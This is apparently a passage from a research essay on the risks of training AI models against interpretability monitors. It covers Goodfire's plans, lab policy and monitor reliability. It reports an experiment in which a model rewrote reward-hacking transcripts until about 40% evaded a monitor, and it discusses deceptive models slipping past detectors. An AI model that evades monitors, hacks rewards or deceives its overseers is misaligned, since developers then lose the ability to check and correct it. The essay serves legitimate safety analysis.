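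In *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, one critic argues that choosing among labelled components would help only if developers could identify and correctly interpret all of them, because training pressure would otherwise move into the parts they don't understand. Another compares the plan to a clever design for a perpetual motion machine. Existing tools do leave part of a network unexplained, so some of the pressure seems likely to move there. But neither critic gives a reason to think this would cancel the benefit, and an experiment would have to measure whether it does.

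In the discussion thread *themanxloiner's shortform*, a critic described Goodfire as a company whose whole value proposition was to measure misalignment and then train against the measurement. McGrath replied that he would endorse the technique for a frontier training run only with a strong solution for separating training from testing. He also committed Goodfire to not working on self-improving superintelligence.

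McGrath called the leading AI companies "terrible customers" because there are only a few of them and each would want exclusive rights. Any deal would therefore have to be enormous, which would give the company good reason to build the technology itself. But he said Goodfire might still want to sell them monitoring tools, methods with limited effects on capability, or a training technique that had met a high standard of evidence.

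The critic thought an acquisition was more likely than a sale, and couldn't see how Goodfire's investors expected to make money except from frontier training. Nanda suggested scientific discovery as another source of income, and McGrath confirmed that training on interpretability was one of several directions and not crucial to the company's profits. The critic also trusted Goodfire less because it had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements. McGrath called this fair and said the agreements were no longer part of the default paperwork.

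Goodfire has since turned the idea into a product. Its *Understand and debug your AI model* advertises Silico, "the platform for intentional model design", and cites the hallucination work among its results. This is compatible with McGrath's conditions, which were about frontier training runs, but training on internals is now more prominent in the company's business than his February replies suggested.

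### Would frontier laboratories find it hard to adopt?

Nanda is calm about research partly because he sees no imminent risk. He expects large laboratories to avoid changing their heavily optimised training systems unless the gains are large and there is serious political will.

A critic with experience of large codebases disagreed. In reinforcement learning, a laboratory can run each response through the model again, apply a probe to the hidden states and add the probe's score to the reward. The critic estimated that this would take a few days to implement. Reward models are a precedent, since they often amount to a linear probe on a language model's last layer.

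Nanda conceded that this version would be "only fairly annoying rather than very annoying". The extra pass through the model takes more compute, and laboratories resist complexity because failed runs are expensive. He still expected regular refitting to be much harder, though the critic disagreed about that too. The simple version seems feasible whichever of them is right, so engineering difficulty would do little to stop laboratories from adopting a method that clearly improves a model.

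### A laboratory's policy, and how it has held up

In an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that it doesn't train against monitoring of chains of thought or hidden states, with two exceptions. Filters with access to chains of thought had screened some of the fine-tuning data taken from earlier models, and a technical error had given the code that computes rewards access to chains of thought in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. Anthropic was unsure how this had affected the model's reasoning, but thought it might have influenced the model's ability to keep secrets.

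The policy allows developers to learn from what the monitors find. When an audit or monitor reveals a problem, Anthropic builds a simple evaluation that reproduces it and tests fixes against that evaluation. It takes the training data for the fix from a third source and does not use the monitors in the process. This resembles the usual split between training, validation and test sets. The monitors' findings still influence training indirectly, but much less strongly than a gradient or reward would.

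An experiment in the same report suggests why the separation matters. Anthropic took transcripts of reward hacking that its training monitor reliably caught and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to be less detectable. None of the tested hacks fell below the threshold for a severe issue after one attempt, but about 40% did when the model had up to 50 edits and access to the monitor's reasoning. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because Anthropic doesn't train against the monitor. Its confidence in the monitor therefore depends partly on keeping to that policy.

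#### Is there a test worth protecting?

How much a developer gives up by training on interpretability depends on how good a test it would have been. If the detector in the earlier example caught only 20% of deceptive models, 16 deceptive models would pass along with 76 honest ones, so 17% of the passing models would be deceptive. That is only slightly lower than the 20% without any test, so the developer would give up little by training on the detector.

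Nanda thinks current tools are closer to this case. He doesn't trust any existing lie detector, and in February he considered Anthropic's use of interpretability in its safety reports experimental and not something their conclusions depended on. In April, Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview included a full section on the model's internals. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of that section, an automated system sampled transcripts during training and looked for sparse-autoencoder features linked to deception, reward hacking and awareness of being tested. So at least one laboratory already uses hidden states as a check, and that check would become less useful if training made them less informative. Even now, it may miss a model that deceives skilfully.

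#### Would caution survive?

Anthropic has a mixed record of keeping chains of thought out of the training signal. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the safety research group Redwood Research, lists earlier cases. Claude Opus 4's chains of thought were visible to the training signal, apparently because the company hadn't decided whether to prevent this. Another error exposed some of Claude Opus 4.6's chains of thought, mostly near the end of training. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after noticing that error, and that riskier future models will require much more care.

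Accidents of this kind are less likely with hidden states, since reward code rarely has access to them and someone would have to connect a probe on purpose. Commercial pressure is a more likely reason for training on them. McGrath's conditions and Anthropic's policy are both voluntary, and would be hardest to keep if a probe reward made a product noticeably better while the damage to later audits remained uncertain.
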